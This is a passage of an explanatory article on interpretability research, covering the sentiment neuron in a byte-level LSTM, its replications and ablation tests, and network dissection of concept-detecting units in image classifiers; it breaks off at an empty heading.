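# Finding concepts in single neurons: the sentiment neuron, network dissection and GAN dissection

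## What is a unit, and why look for concepts in single ones?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by computing millions of small sums. Training adjusts the numbers used in those sums until the outputs are right. Training doesn't specify what the intermediate results should mean, and nobody can say what most of them mean, if anything. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out what they mean.

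Between 2017 and 2020, several groups reported that single numbers inside a trained network stood for things people have words for. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found one that tracked whether a review was favourable. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, found some in an image classifier that rose where a picture showed airplanes or snow. In a network that generates pictures of churches, they could add doors or remove trees by forcing about twenty such numbers up or down.

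### Layers, units and activations

A network computes in stages called *layers*. Each layer takes the previous layer's list of numbers and outputs a new list. A *unit* is one position in that list, and its *activation* is the number there for a particular input. To compute an activation, the network multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products, and usually applies a fixed function to the total. A common choice, the rectifier, replaces negative totals with zero and leaves the others unchanged. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the activations change with the input. Researchers often call units "neurons", after the brain cells that inspired them, as in "the sentiment neuron" and in work on language models.

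Most older image networks are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a small set of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. Each filter produces a grid of activations that roughly maps where its pattern occurs. The filter and its map together count as one unit, also called a channel. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) studied a network whose fifth convolutional layer has 256 units, each with a map of 13 by 13 positions, so one photograph produces 43,264 activations in that layer. In a text model, the positions run along the text. Radford and colleagues studied a model that reads one byte, or roughly one character, at a time, and each of its 4,096 units has a new activation after every byte.

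### Directions, probes and ablation

With n units, the activations that an input produces are the coordinates of a point in a space of n dimensions, one axis per unit. A *direction* in that space is a list of n weights. To read off how strongly an input points along it, multiply each activation a by its weight w and add:

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

A single unit is the direction with a weight of 1 on that unit and 0 on all the others. A layer with n units has infinitely many directions, so saying that a network has a unit for trees is a rather strong claim, because it means the network represents trees along one of the n axes. Such a representation is called *axis-aligned*.

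The usual tool for finding a concept's direction is a *linear probe*. Researchers record a layer's activations on inputs with and without the concept, then train a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart using only a weighted sum and a threshold. The learned weights are the direction. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their probes to thermometers at many points in the network, because a probe measures the network without changing it. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error at naming an image's category fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last, with almost no increases along the way.

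They also found that, on pictures of handwritten digits, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across layers whose weights were still random. A probe can therefore succeed on a layer that has learned nothing, because even a random transformation may make the classes easier to separate. A good score means that the information is present in the layer, but it isn't evidence that the network uses it.

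To learn how a network uses a unit, researchers change the unit's activation and watch what happens to the output. *Ablation* means forcing the activation to zero or another fixed value. Bau and colleagues ablated units in a trained network without retraining it, so the rest of the network could not adapt to the loss. *Insertion* means forcing chosen units to a high value to make a concept appear.

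### Local and distributed codes

Researchers were debating how a network should store its concepts before any of these experiments. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) contrasted a *local* code, in which each concept has its own unit, with a *distributed* code, in which each concept is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns.

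Hinton and colleagues conceded that a local code is easier to build and to understand. When each concept has its own unit, a theorist can name the unit and know what it stands for. A distributed code, however, automatically generalises from one concept to similar ones. In their example, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing the connections that lead out of the chimpanzee pattern. The gorilla pattern shares many of the same active units, so the change also makes the network tend to associate gorillas with liking onions. With one unit per animal, the gorilla unit would be unaffected, and generalising would need a separate mechanism. Sharing units also has a drawback. If "chimpanzee" and "onion" are alternative patterns over the same units, the network has difficulty representing both at once, so Hinton and colleagues had to give the eater and the food separate groups of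 units.

If the code is local, a researcher can interpret the network by going through its units one by one and writing down what each is for. This method may be close to useless if the code is distributed, even though the network contains just as much information.

### Two units, two concepts

In a local code, a layer with two units might have the activations (1, 0) for a tree and (0, 1) for a door. When an image contains both, the activations add. Rotating these activations by 45 degrees moves each point (x, y) to (0.71x − 0.71y, 0.71x + 0.71y), where 0.71 is the rounded sine and cosine of 45 degrees.

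| The image contains | Original layer (unit 1, unit 2) | Rotated layer (unit 1, unit 2) |
|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| A only | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| B only | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| both | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

The rotation loses no information. The distance between any two rows stays the same (1.41 between A and B), and a linear probe works equally well on either layer. The weights for detecting A are (1, 0) in the original layer and (0.71, 0.71) in the rotated one, and in both layers the weighted sum is 1 when A is present and 0 when it is absent. For B, the weights change from (0, 1) to (−0.71, 0.71).

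Someone who inspects the rotated layer one unit at a time will no longer find a unit that stands for one concept. Unit 1 goes up for trees and down for doors, and it is zero when the image has both or neither. Unit 2 goes up for trees and also for doors.

Ablation also fails in the rotated layer. In the original layer, setting unit 1 to zero deletes A and leaves B unchanged. In the rotated layer, zeroing unit 1 moves both A and B to (0, 0.71), so later layers receive the same input for both. Deleting A without affecting B would require subtracting along the direction (0.71, 0.71), which changes both units.

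Training may favor the first layer over the second because the fixed function acts on each unit separately. A rectifier leaves the original layer unchanged but sets the −0.71 in the rotated layer to zero. If networks only computed weighted sums, either layer would serve equally well, since the next layer could undo the rotation with its own weights. So there is some reason to expect concepts to line up with single units, but no guarantee that they do. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that random combinations of units looked just as meaningful as the units themselves. More recently, *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) found that the units of 12 language models match linguistic features, brain recordings and one another better than randomly rotated axes do, but clearly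 less well than the best possible rotation.

### Why single units drew attention

The idea that a single cell might represent a single concept comes from neuroscience. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, a 2021 review, traces it to the 1960s, when Lettvin imagined a "grandmother cell" that responds to the sight of one's grandmother and Konorski proposed similar cells for categories of objects.

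*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) provides evidence from eight epilepsy patients, who looked at pictures while electrodes implanted for medical reasons recorded activity in their brains. One neuron fired in response to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and barely or not at all to the other 80 pictures. Another fired in response to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. Of 993 recorded signals (some from one neuron, some from several that the electrode could not separate), 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded consistently to different pictures of the same person, animal, building or object.

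Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not think they had found one cell per concept. Eight of the 51 cells responded to two different people or things. They also pointed out that a session lasts about half an hour and covers a tiny sample of everything a person could recognise, so they would be very unlikely to find a picture that drives a given cell unless the cell responds to other things too. According to the 2021 review, the Aniston neuron also fired at Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

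In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) said they were inspired by the grandmother cell. They trained a network with a billion connections on unlabelled stills from 10 million YouTube videos, then searched it for the unit that best separated faces from other images. That unit was right 81.7% of the time. Answering "no face" every time would have scored 64.8%, and the best of 100,000 simple filters scored 74%. Other units reached about 77% for human bodies and 75% for cat faces. These detectors are mediocre, but they were interesting because the network learned them without labels.

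Zhou and colleagues got a richer set of detectors from a network that had learned to sort photographs into 205 kinds of place, such as bedrooms and art galleries. Its training labels named only the place, not the objects in it. Paid workers looked at the 60 images that activated each unit most and wrote down what the images had in common. In the last convolutional stage, 15 of the 256 units responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps. Another 115 did not detect any object.

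The precursor in text is *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015), in which Karpathy, Johnson and Li trained networks to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux source code. One unit's activation started high at the start of each line and fell until the line break, like a counter. Other units switched on inside quotation marks, or rose as the code's indentation deepened. The quotation unit kept its state for about 230 characters, although the training procedure could trace dependencies over no more than 100.

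### What a claim about a unit has to establish

These early studies watched units respond. None of them switched a unit off to see what would change. That leaves a good deal open, because a statement like "this is the tree unit" runs together three questions:

1. Does the unit's activation correlate with the concept?
2. Does the unit cause the behaviour that involves the concept?
3. Is the unit the only place where the network holds the concept?

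Correlation is the easiest to test, but it is also easy to overstate. The 60 images that activate a unit most strongly show only what it responds to at the top of its range, and it may respond to something else at middling activations. Searching thousands of units for the best match also tends to produce one that looks better than it is. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require more than correlation. They say a neuron corresponds to "blue" if its value is high whenever the word is "blue" and near zero otherwise, and if changing that value shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things.

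That last condition is causal, so only an intervention can test it. When Radford and colleagues held their sentiment unit at a positive value, the model generated favourable reviews, and when they held it at a negative value, it generated mostly complaints. If the unit had only correlated with sentiment and had no influence downstream, changing its value would not have changed the text.

A unit can pass both tests without being the only place where the model represents the concept. Radford and colleagues classified film reviews with 92.30% accuracy using a threshold on the sentiment unit alone, and with 92.88% accuracy using all 4,096 units. They took the small gap to suggest that this one unit holds almost all of the model's information about sentiment. But the gap measures only what the other 4,095 units add to the first, and it could be just as small if those units held a complete second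 copy of the same information. To check, one would remove the sentiment unit and measure how well a probe can predict sentiment from the rest. The same caution applies to directions. Barez and colleagues give the example of a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing a request, and note that the model may also represent refusal in other layers and in other forms that nobody has found.

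## What did the sentiment neuron show?

The sentiment neuron came out of a project that had little to do with explaining networks. In April 2017, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI wanted a network to learn, from unlabelled text, a representation good enough for judging whether a review is favourable. Earlier attempts had done rather badly, and they suspected the training text was the reason. One popular training corpus consisted of books, with romance and fantasy the most common genres, and a network is unlikely to learn from novels how people complain about products. So they trained on 82 million Amazon product reviews instead, written between 1996 and 2014 and totalling 38 billion bytes.

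### What a recurrent network stores

The network reads a text one byte at a time. It is *recurrent*, meaning that it carries a list of numbers forward from each byte to the next. After every byte it outputs a probability for each possible next byte, and training adjusts the weights so that the actual next byte gets a higher probability. The list is the network's only record of the earlier text, so it has to hold anything that will help predict later bytes. Sentiment is useful for this because, after "I bought this for my mother and she", the next letters are more likely to spell "loves" if the review has been positive so far.

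The design is a variant of *long short-term memory*, or LSTM. Carvalho, in *concept neurons*, a master's project at the University of Freiburg that repeated part of the work, gives the standard rule by which each unit updates the value c that it stores:

new c = f × old c + i × g

Here f and i are *gates*, numbers between 0 and 1, and g is a candidate value between −1 and 1. The network computes all three at every byte, from that byte and the previous outputs of all the units. When f is near 1 and i is near 0, the unit keeps its stored value, possibly for hundreds of bytes. When f is near 0, the unit discards most of its stored value. Suppose a unit stores 0.80 and a mildly negative word arrives, giving f = 0.99, i = 0.10 and g = −0.50. The new value is 0.792 − 0.050 = 0.742.

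Each unit has its own f, i and g, and the rule never adds one unit's stored value to another's. Units affect one another only through the gates and candidates. This separation matters when asking why a concept should end up on a single unit.

Radford and colleagues used a *multiplicative* LSTM because it learned faster in their trials. In this kind of network, each input byte has its own rule for moving from one state to the next. Their model had a single layer of 4,096 units, and training it on one pass through the reviews took about a month on four graphics processors. To represent a text, they took the 4,096 stored values after the last byte and squashed each into the range from −1 to 1.

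### Finding the unit

To judge sentiment, they put a linear probe on top. It was a logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a probability that the text is favourable. They fitted the weights to labelled examples with an *L1 penalty*, which means minimising

prediction error + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₄₀₉₆|)

where λ sets the price of a weight. The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, which helps when there are thousands of activations and few labels. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the announcement that went with the paper, the team noticed that the classifier was using surprisingly few units. On a closer look, one of them was highly predictive by itself.

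That unit's value tracks sentiment as the text goes on. It changes a lot at words such as "best" and "horrendous", and often changes again when a sentence ends. In a sentence about something that "got lost in the film", the value drops after "lost" and drops further at the full stop, even though the words in between are neutral. Across the IMDB collection of full-length film reviews, the unit's final values form two clearly separated peaks, one for favourable reviews and one for unfavourable ones.

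In the blog post *Sentiment Neuron*, Chada (2017) ran the released model on Yelp reviews and saw the same jumps at full stops. The post also reports some failures. In one review, the unit went positive at a sarcastic opening and again at the end, where the unhappy customer recommended a different restaurant.

The L1 penalty can give zero weight to a unit that tracks sentiment if another unit carries the same signal more strongly. Suppose two units both track sentiment perfectly, but the second unit's response varies only 0.8 times as much as the first's. To get a total response of 1, the classifier can put a weight of 1 on the first unit, for a penalty of 1, or a weight of 1.25 on the second, for a penalty of 1.25. Splitting the response equally between them, with weights of 0.5 and 0.625, gives a penalty of 1.125. The penalty is lowest when the classifier uses the first unit alone. If the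 penalty were on squared weights, the best weights would be about 0.61 and 0.49, so both units would get substantial weight.

One very large weight in an L1-regularized classifier shows which unit the concept can be read from with the smallest penalty, but it isn't evidence that the other units lack information about the concept.

### How accurate was it?

On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews, the classifier that used all 4,096 units reached 91.8% accuracy. The previous best was 90.2%, from a combination of 30 models. The classifier needed only 11 labelled sentences to match an earlier convolutional network trained on all 6,920, and 232 to match the 30-model combination. On the Treebank's harder task, which uses finer grades of sentiment, it fell slightly short of the record (52.9% against 53.6%).

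On IMDB, a threshold on the single unit classified sentiment with 92.30% accuracy, 0.58 points below the full set of units. The single unit did better than a strong classifier built on short sequences of words (91.87%), but worse than the best system of the time (94.09%).

The results on Yelp reviews were weaker. With all the units, accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples, and ten thousand times as many labels added little more than a percentage point. The final accuracy was 95.22%, just below the 95.64% of a linear classifier based on which word sequences occur. Radford and colleagues offered several reasons. Yelp reviewers care about hospitality, location and atmosphere, which rarely come up in product reviews. A model that works byte by byte may concentrate on the last few sentences of a long text. And a linear classifier trained on fixed activations can learn only a limited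 amount, however many labels it gets.

Chada classified Yelp reviews using only the sign of the sentiment unit, with no fitting, and got 93.67% accuracy, compared with 94.86% using all the units. The post presents this as classification without labels, which slightly overstates the result, because someone still needed labels to pick that unit out of 4,096.

The results on other tasks were mixed. The representation scored 94.6% at telling subjective sentences from objective ones, which was below the best of six earlier systems (95.5%) but above the other five. It did clearly worse than existing systems at rating how closely two image captions agree in meaning.

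### Did it happen again?

A single unit in one network could be a fluke, so it helps that other people trained their own networks. In *Large Scale Language Modeling*, Puri, Kirby and colleagues (2018) at the chip maker NVIDIA cut the month of training to about four hours by using 128 processors. Their fastest run was slightly less accurate (90.1% on the Treebank), while a version with 8,192 units reached 93.8%. Both accuracy figures come from using all the units together.

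The single unit's score appears only in the notes that accompany NVIDIA's code, *sentiment discovery*. There the L1 classifier kept 107 units and scored 91.27% on the Treebank, and the top unit alone scored 86.71%. Carvalho trained a plain LSTM with 2,048 units on about 65 million of the reviews. One weight again stood out from the rest. All the units together scored 84.8%, and the unit with that weight scored 80% alone.

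In Carvalho's network, the unit was positive for complaints and negative for praise, the reverse of the original. According to the NVIDIA notes, the sign varies between training runs. This is expected because nothing in training fixes the sign. Negating a unit's candidate value and every weight applied to the unit's output leaves the network computing the same function.

The amount of training text strongly affects whether a sentiment unit appears. Denk (2018), in *Finding Semantic Units in Deep Language Models*, a bachelor's thesis at Freiburg, trained networks on 0.2, 2 and 20 million Amazon reviews. A sentiment unit appeared with the largest set but not with the smallest.

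OpenAI had suggested that the phenomenon is "a general property of certain large neural networks" that learn to predict what comes next. Denk tried two other concepts. A network trained on 23,220 emails had a unit that was of some use for detecting spam, scoring 87% in one set of runs against 91% for all the units together. A network trained on 57,650 song lyrics had no unit for whether a song is happy or sad, but the network had hardly picked up mood at all. All its units together scored about 62%, compared with 72.5% for an earlier system. These results provide little evidence for or against OpenAI's guess, partly because both collections are smaller than the 200,000 reviews that failed to produce a sentiment unit.

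### Holding the unit at a fixed value

The evidence so far is correlational, but generating text provides causal evidence. The model generates text by sampling a byte from its predicted probabilities for the next byte, feeding that byte back in as input, and repeating. Radford and colleagues had the model generate reviews while they set the sentiment unit to +1 or −1 at every step.

With the unit set to +1, the published samples are nearly all praise, such as "Best hammock ever!" With it set to −1, they are mostly complaints. All of these contain something negative, but some also contain positive sentences. One opens with "Great little item," followed by a complaint about how it fits on a crib. Radford and colleagues suspected that the positive sentences appear because the training data has more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

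OpenAI called the unit a "direct dial" for sentiment. The paper includes only a handful of samples and no count of successes and failures, so it can't show how reliably the unit controls sentiment.

Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, counted how often generated reviews kept the sentiment of the real reviews they were based on. They were studying how easily someone could flood a shopping site with fake reviews. They took 1,000 real reviews each from Amazon and Yelp, and had a multiplicative LSTM with 4,096 units write 20 new reviews from each real review. The model wrote freely in one condition, and in the other they fixed its sentiment unit at +1 or −1 to match the original review. A separate classifier, about 96% accurate on real reviews, then judged whether each fake had the same sentiment as its original.

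On Amazon, fixing the unit raised the share of matching reviews from 63.2% to 70.7%. On Yelp, the share went from 71.0% to 70.1%, a change within the margin of error. So even with the unit at its extreme for the whole review, about three in ten reviews had the wrong sentiment, as measured by the classifier. The unit pushes the text toward one sentiment, but other things in the network also affect it, including whatever the model has picked up from the opening text.

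Some of these other influences may also carry sentiment. Chada tried fixing other units that had fairly large weights. With unit 801 fixed at −1, the model wrote that something was the greatest movie ever. That is a single sample, and Chada claimed only "some correlation".

Other researchers took up the idea but built the sentiment unit into the model themselves. *Image Captioning at Will* (2018) describes a captioning model with such a unit, which the training procedure sets to −1, 0 or 1 according to each caption's label. The user can then choose the tone of a caption by setting the unit. The unit represents sentiment because its designers gave it that role, which is much easier than finding a sentiment unit that a model has learned on its own.

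### What happens without the unit?

The strongest claim in the 2017 work was OpenAI's statement that the neuron contains "almost all of the sentiment signal", which is consistent with the paper's interpretation of the small gap on IMDB. Testing whether the other units hold a second copy of that signal requires removing this neuron and checking what the others still encode.

In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019), Donnelly and Roegiest used the weights OpenAI had released and trained one classifier on all the units, one on all except the sentiment unit, and one on the sentiment unit alone.

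| Test set | All 4,096 units | Without the sentiment unit | Sentiment unit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (sentences) | 91.76% | 91.87% | 88.52% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews (sentences) | 87.52% | 86.96% | 84.52% |
| Customer reviews of products (sentences) | 91.38% | 90.72% | 88.33% |
| IMDB film reviews (full length) | 92.28% | 91.77% | 91.46% |

Removing the unit lowers accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points on three of the test sets and does not lower it on the Treebank. Donnelly and Roegiest read the Treebank figures as a sign that the unit can interfere with the classifier. But a rise of 0.11 points on a test of fewer than 2,000 sentences amounts to about two sentences, which is too few to support that conclusion. The main result, that the classifier can get nearly all the information it needs from other units, is still hard to dispute.

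The last column shows that using the unit alone lowers accuracy by less than a point on IMDB, much as the original paper had reported, but by about three points on the three sets of single sentences. On the Treebank, that means roughly 40% more mistakes. The NVIDIA notes and Carvalho show even larger drops on the Treebank, of between four and five points. The "almost all" claim was based on long film reviews and looks weaker on short texts. This is probably because a long review repeats its verdict often enough for a rough measure to detect it, while a single sentence gives it only one chance.

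Donnelly and Roegiest then asked how many other units it takes to match the sentiment unit. They trained 1,000 classifiers on the Treebank, each using 100 units chosen at random. Most scored higher than the sentiment unit alone, which fell in the lower tail of the distribution. Only about one in 40 random sets of this size would include the sentiment unit, so its presence can't explain the result. They also removed units one at a time, starting with those with the highest weights, and accuracy stayed above that of the sentiment unit until only about 100 were left. A few other individual units came close to its accuracy.

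Comparing 100 units with the sentiment unit alone favors the 100, because a classifier can combine many weak hints from them. It takes about 100 typical units to match the sentiment unit. The sentiment unit carries an unusual amount of information about sentiment, but other units carry some too.

It is worth keeping three claims apart here:

- The unit is *sufficient* for good accuracy. This is true, especially for long reviews.
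- The unit is *necessary* for good accuracy. This is false, since a new classifier does about as well without it.
- The unit is the *only place* where the network holds sentiment. This is false too, and for the same reason, because a classifier can't read from the other units what isn't there.

These results don't show whether the language model itself needs the unit. Donnelly and Roegiest removed it only from the activations given to the classifier, after the model had read the text. While the model was reading, the unit still fed into the gates of all the others, so their sentiment information may come partly from it. One could test this by holding the unit at zero while the model reads, then checking whether a probe can still recover sentiment and whether the model gets worse at predicting the next byte. Donnelly and Roegiest did not run that experiment.

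There was a precedent for their result, and Radford and colleagues had cited it. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) studied word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers (50 in this case) that stand for words. In GloVe, a popular kind of word vector, a single position dominated almost every task they tried. When they removed that position and retrained the network, a different one took over. When they removed both, the network relied on most of the other positions instead, and its accuracy did not drop. Both dominant positions tracked how common a word is. The 2017 paper correctly cites this work as another case of a few positions being strongly tied to particular tasks, but the experiment also showed that such positions can be dispensable.

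### One word at the end

The classifier uses only the state after the last byte, and the sentiment unit changes with the sentiment of the most recent text, so a word added to the end of a review may easily cause a wrong classification. Donnelly and Roegiest tested this by adding "Wonderful" or "Terrible" to the end of every test review. Their classifier used all the units, so they tested the whole final state, not just the sentiment unit.

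On the Treebank, adding "Wonderful" lowered accuracy from 91.76% to 52.17%, which is close to chance, and adding "Terrible" lowered it to 72.16%. On customer reviews, "Terrible" lowered accuracy more (to 48.01%) than "Wonderful" did (to 77.06%). On the longer IMDB reviews, one extra word lowered accuracy by only a point or two, but ten extra words brought it close to 50%.

A simple fix is to average each unit's activation over the whole text. On the Treebank, this lowers accuracy to 88.03%, but adding an extra "Wonderful" or "Terrible" no longer hurts it. On IMDB, averaging is slightly more accurate than using the final state, even on unaltered reviews. So the network did register sentiment throughout the review, and much of the fragility came from using only the final state.

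This fits the remark by Radford and colleagues about the last few sentences. It fits less well with Chada, who found no difference in length between the Yelp reviews that the unit classified correctly and those it misclassified. Perhaps most people end a review in the same mood as they wrote the rest.

### Why one unit?

Radford and colleagues called it an open question why the network represented sentiment so neatly. They suggested that sentiment is very useful for predicting the text of a review, and that the LSTM's gates, which act on each unit separately, "may encourage axis-aligned representations".

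The first suggestion has some support. Denk's networks needed a lot of reviews before a sentiment unit appeared, as we would expect if a network learns sentiment because it helps prediction. The poor result on image captions, which are nothing like reviews, also supports it. But usefulness only explains why the network represents sentiment at all, not why it uses a single unit, since a direction spread over 500 units could help prediction just as much.

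The second suggestion does address the location. An LSTM unit with its own gates can protect its value from other activity in the network, so it makes a natural storage slot. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) describes a clear case. To choose between "is" and "are", a model has to remember whether the subject was singular or plural, even when other nouns come in between. The study found one unit for singular and another for plural, and traced how their gates store the number at the subject and preserve it until the verb. Ablating these units, a kind of test never done on the sentiment unit, affected the model's choice of verb, and the effect depended on whether the subject was singular or plural.

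Gates don't force every concept onto one unit, though. Carvalho also trained an LSTM on Wikipedia articles and looked for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. Some could be read from one unit, while others in the same network needed several.

More awkward evidence comes from networks trained directly on sentiment. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks to label reviews as positive or negative. They used four network designs, three with gates and one without, on three collections of reviews. To see what a network stores, they searched for its resting points, which are states that hardly change when no input arrives.

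In nearly every case the resting points lay along a line. A word like "great" pushes the state one way along the line, "horrible" pushes it the other way, and a neutral word leaves it roughly where it is. In effect, the network keeps a running total of good and bad words as a position on the line. The LSTM studied most closely could hold this total for about 1,000 words, whereas the average Yelp review has about 175. Two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in its state.

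So these networks, too, reduced sentiment to nearly a single number. But the line ran across many LSTM units, so the activity of individual units looked "inscrutable". The network without gates also had the line. The task therefore appears to be enough to make the storage one-dimensional, and gates appear to be neither necessary for this nor enough to put the result on one unit. Unlike the network in the 2017 paper, these networks learned from labels and only had to classify, so gates may still favour single units in a language model that has to keep track of many things at once. Training the same language model on the same reviews with and without gates would test this directly, but none of these studies did so.

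Later language models are transformers, which have no such gates. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that a single direction in a transformer's activations also captures most of sentiment.

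## How does network dissection match units to concepts?

Radford and colleagues found their sentiment unit because they were already training a classifier for sentiment. To find units for other concepts that way, one would have to choose each concept in advance and train a classifier for it. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the search for units in image networks in *Network Dissection*. Their method compares every unit in a layer with about 1,200 concepts and names the unit after its best match, if the match is good enough. The 2014 study of scene networks had paid people to name the units. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) point out that paying people to do this doesn't scale to later, larger networks, in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the automated method.

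### The labelled images

The method needs images already marked to show where each concept appears. Bau and colleagues merged five existing collections into one called Broden (for "broadly and densely labeled"). It covers 584 kinds of object, 468 scenes, 234 parts of objects, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. These add up to 1,376, but Bau and colleagues count 1,197 concepts, perhaps because some words fall into more than one category.

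Most labels apply to individual pixels, while a texture or scene label covers the whole image. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg is labeled "cat", "leg" and "black". Objects have an average of 491 example images each, compared with only 38 for scenes.

### From activations to a label

Bau and colleagues run every Broden image through the network, without training it further, and record each unit's activation map. For each unit, they then find the threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, counting every position in every image. In the fifth layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, a map has 169 positions, so on average less than one position per image exceeds the threshold.

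The maps are much coarser than the labels, so the next step enlarges each map to the size of the label image, filling in the values between positions by interpolation. The pixels above the threshold form the unit's *mask*. The pixels that carry a concept's label form the concept's mask. The score for a unit and a concept is their *intersection over union*, or IoU:

IoU = pixels in both masks ÷ pixels in at least one of the masks

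Both totals cover all images with at least one label in the concept's category (for "lamp", all images with labelled objects). An IoU of 1 means the masks match exactly, and 0 means they never overlap.

If a unit's IoU with some concept is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for that concept. If several concepts pass, the unit is labeled with the highest-scoring one. To rate a whole layer, Bau and colleagues count its *unique detectors*, the number of different concepts detected by at least one unit, so fifteen units for buildings would add only one to the count.

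### How weak can a match be?

A cut-off of 0.04 is low. If the images contain a million pixels in total, a unit's mask covers about 5,000 of them.

| Pixels in the concept's mask | Pixels shared with the unit's mask | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 25 | 0.003 |
| 5,000 | 385 | 0.04 |
| 5,000 | 2,308 | 0.30 |
| 125,000 | 5,000 | 0.04 |

In the second row, the masks share 385 pixels and together cover 5,000 + 5,000 − 385 = 9,615, so the ratio is 385 ÷ 9,615 = 0.04. A unit can be labeled "lamp" even when over 92% of its strongest activations fall outside any lamp and it misses over 92% of the lamp pixels.

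This is still well above chance. If the two masks were unrelated, about 0.5% of the unit's 5,000 pixels would land on the concept by accident, which gives the 25 pixels in the first row. This comparison makes the match look somewhat stronger than it is, because the label is the best of 1,197 candidates. But an IoU of 0.04 usually means the unit is related to the concept.

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, the philosopher Freiesleben (2023) objects to these numbers. The 2017 paper doesn't explain its 0.04 threshold, and even its best examples reach only about 0.30. Only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit in ResNet, the network with the most detectors, while up to 37 ResNet units match "airplane".

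Bau and colleagues report that moving the threshold changes how many units count as detectors but doesn't change which networks have more of them. This supports the comparisons between networks, but whether a particular unit counts as a lamp detector may still depend on the threshold.

The unit in the last row of the table never fires outside the concept, yet it scores only 0.04, because the concept covers an eighth of all pixels and the 0.5% cut limits the unit's mask to a small part of that area. Even a flawless detector of something as large as the sky could therefore fail to get a label. A low IoU may mean that the unit fires in the wrong places, or only that its mask is too small.

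In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) measured how units' masks overlapped with their labelled regions in the last layer of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet. On average, 14% of a unit's mask lay inside the region of its label, and the mask covered 15% of that region. The average IoU was 0.05, so these figures include some units below the cut-off. Most of the strongest activations fall outside the labelled concept, so small masks aren't the main reason for the low scores. Coarse maps probably account for some of the misses, since a blurred mask will spill over the edge of a small object.

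### What the counts showed

The score works the same way for any convolutional network, so Bau and colleagues could compare networks that differed in one respect at a time.

In AlexNet, colours and textures dominate the early layers, and objects and parts become common in the last ones. The human descriptions from the 2014 study, used as a check, follow the same pattern. Of the 57 units in the first layer that people could describe, 36 were for colours, 19 for textures and two for objects. In the fifth layer, 114 of 194 were for objects.

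In the last convolutional layer, ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Bau and colleagues took this ranking as a sign that deeper networks are more interpretable, but the networks also differ in width, and a layer with more units has more chances to match a concept. Zhou and colleagues later placed a fifth design, DenseNet, just behind ResNet. They acknowledge that the count may favour large networks. When they divided the count by the number of units, VGG came first.

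Bau and colleagues tested the effect of width by tripling AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units and removing the layers after it. The new network was about half a percentage point less accurate but had many more unique detectors. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added hardly any more. They suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts than this, or that more concepts wouldn't help it recognise places.

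The number of detectors also depends on the training task. Networks trained to name places had more than networks of the same design trained to name objects. A place is largely a collection of objects, so a network can tell a bedroom from a kitchen by finding beds and stoves.

*Self-supervised* networks learn from tasks whose answers are already in the data, such as colouring a grey photograph or putting the shuffled pieces of a picture in order. They had many texture detectors and few object detectors. The differences between them fit their tasks fairly well. A network that learned to predict the sound accompanying a video frame had some detectors for people and cars, while the colouring network, which saw only grey images, had almost no colour detectors. Zhou and colleagues also trained a network to write captions for photographs, and it developed many object detectors, so supervision other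 than category labels can produce them too.

Networks trained from different random starting weights had similar counts. Rotating a layer's activations lowered the count, as did training with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations.

Zhou and colleagues then followed individual units through training. One unit detected roads at first and cars later, and another changed from roads to airplanes. They also retrained an AlexNet to classify places instead of objects. Of the 256 units in its fifth layer, 139 kept their label. Among the 117 that changed, a detector for white dogs became a detector for waterfalls. In 96 of the 117, the old and new concepts shared a shape, texture or colour. This would be expected if these units respond to a visual pattern, such as white and streaky, and are labelled with whichever object shows that pattern most often.

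### Do people accept the labels?

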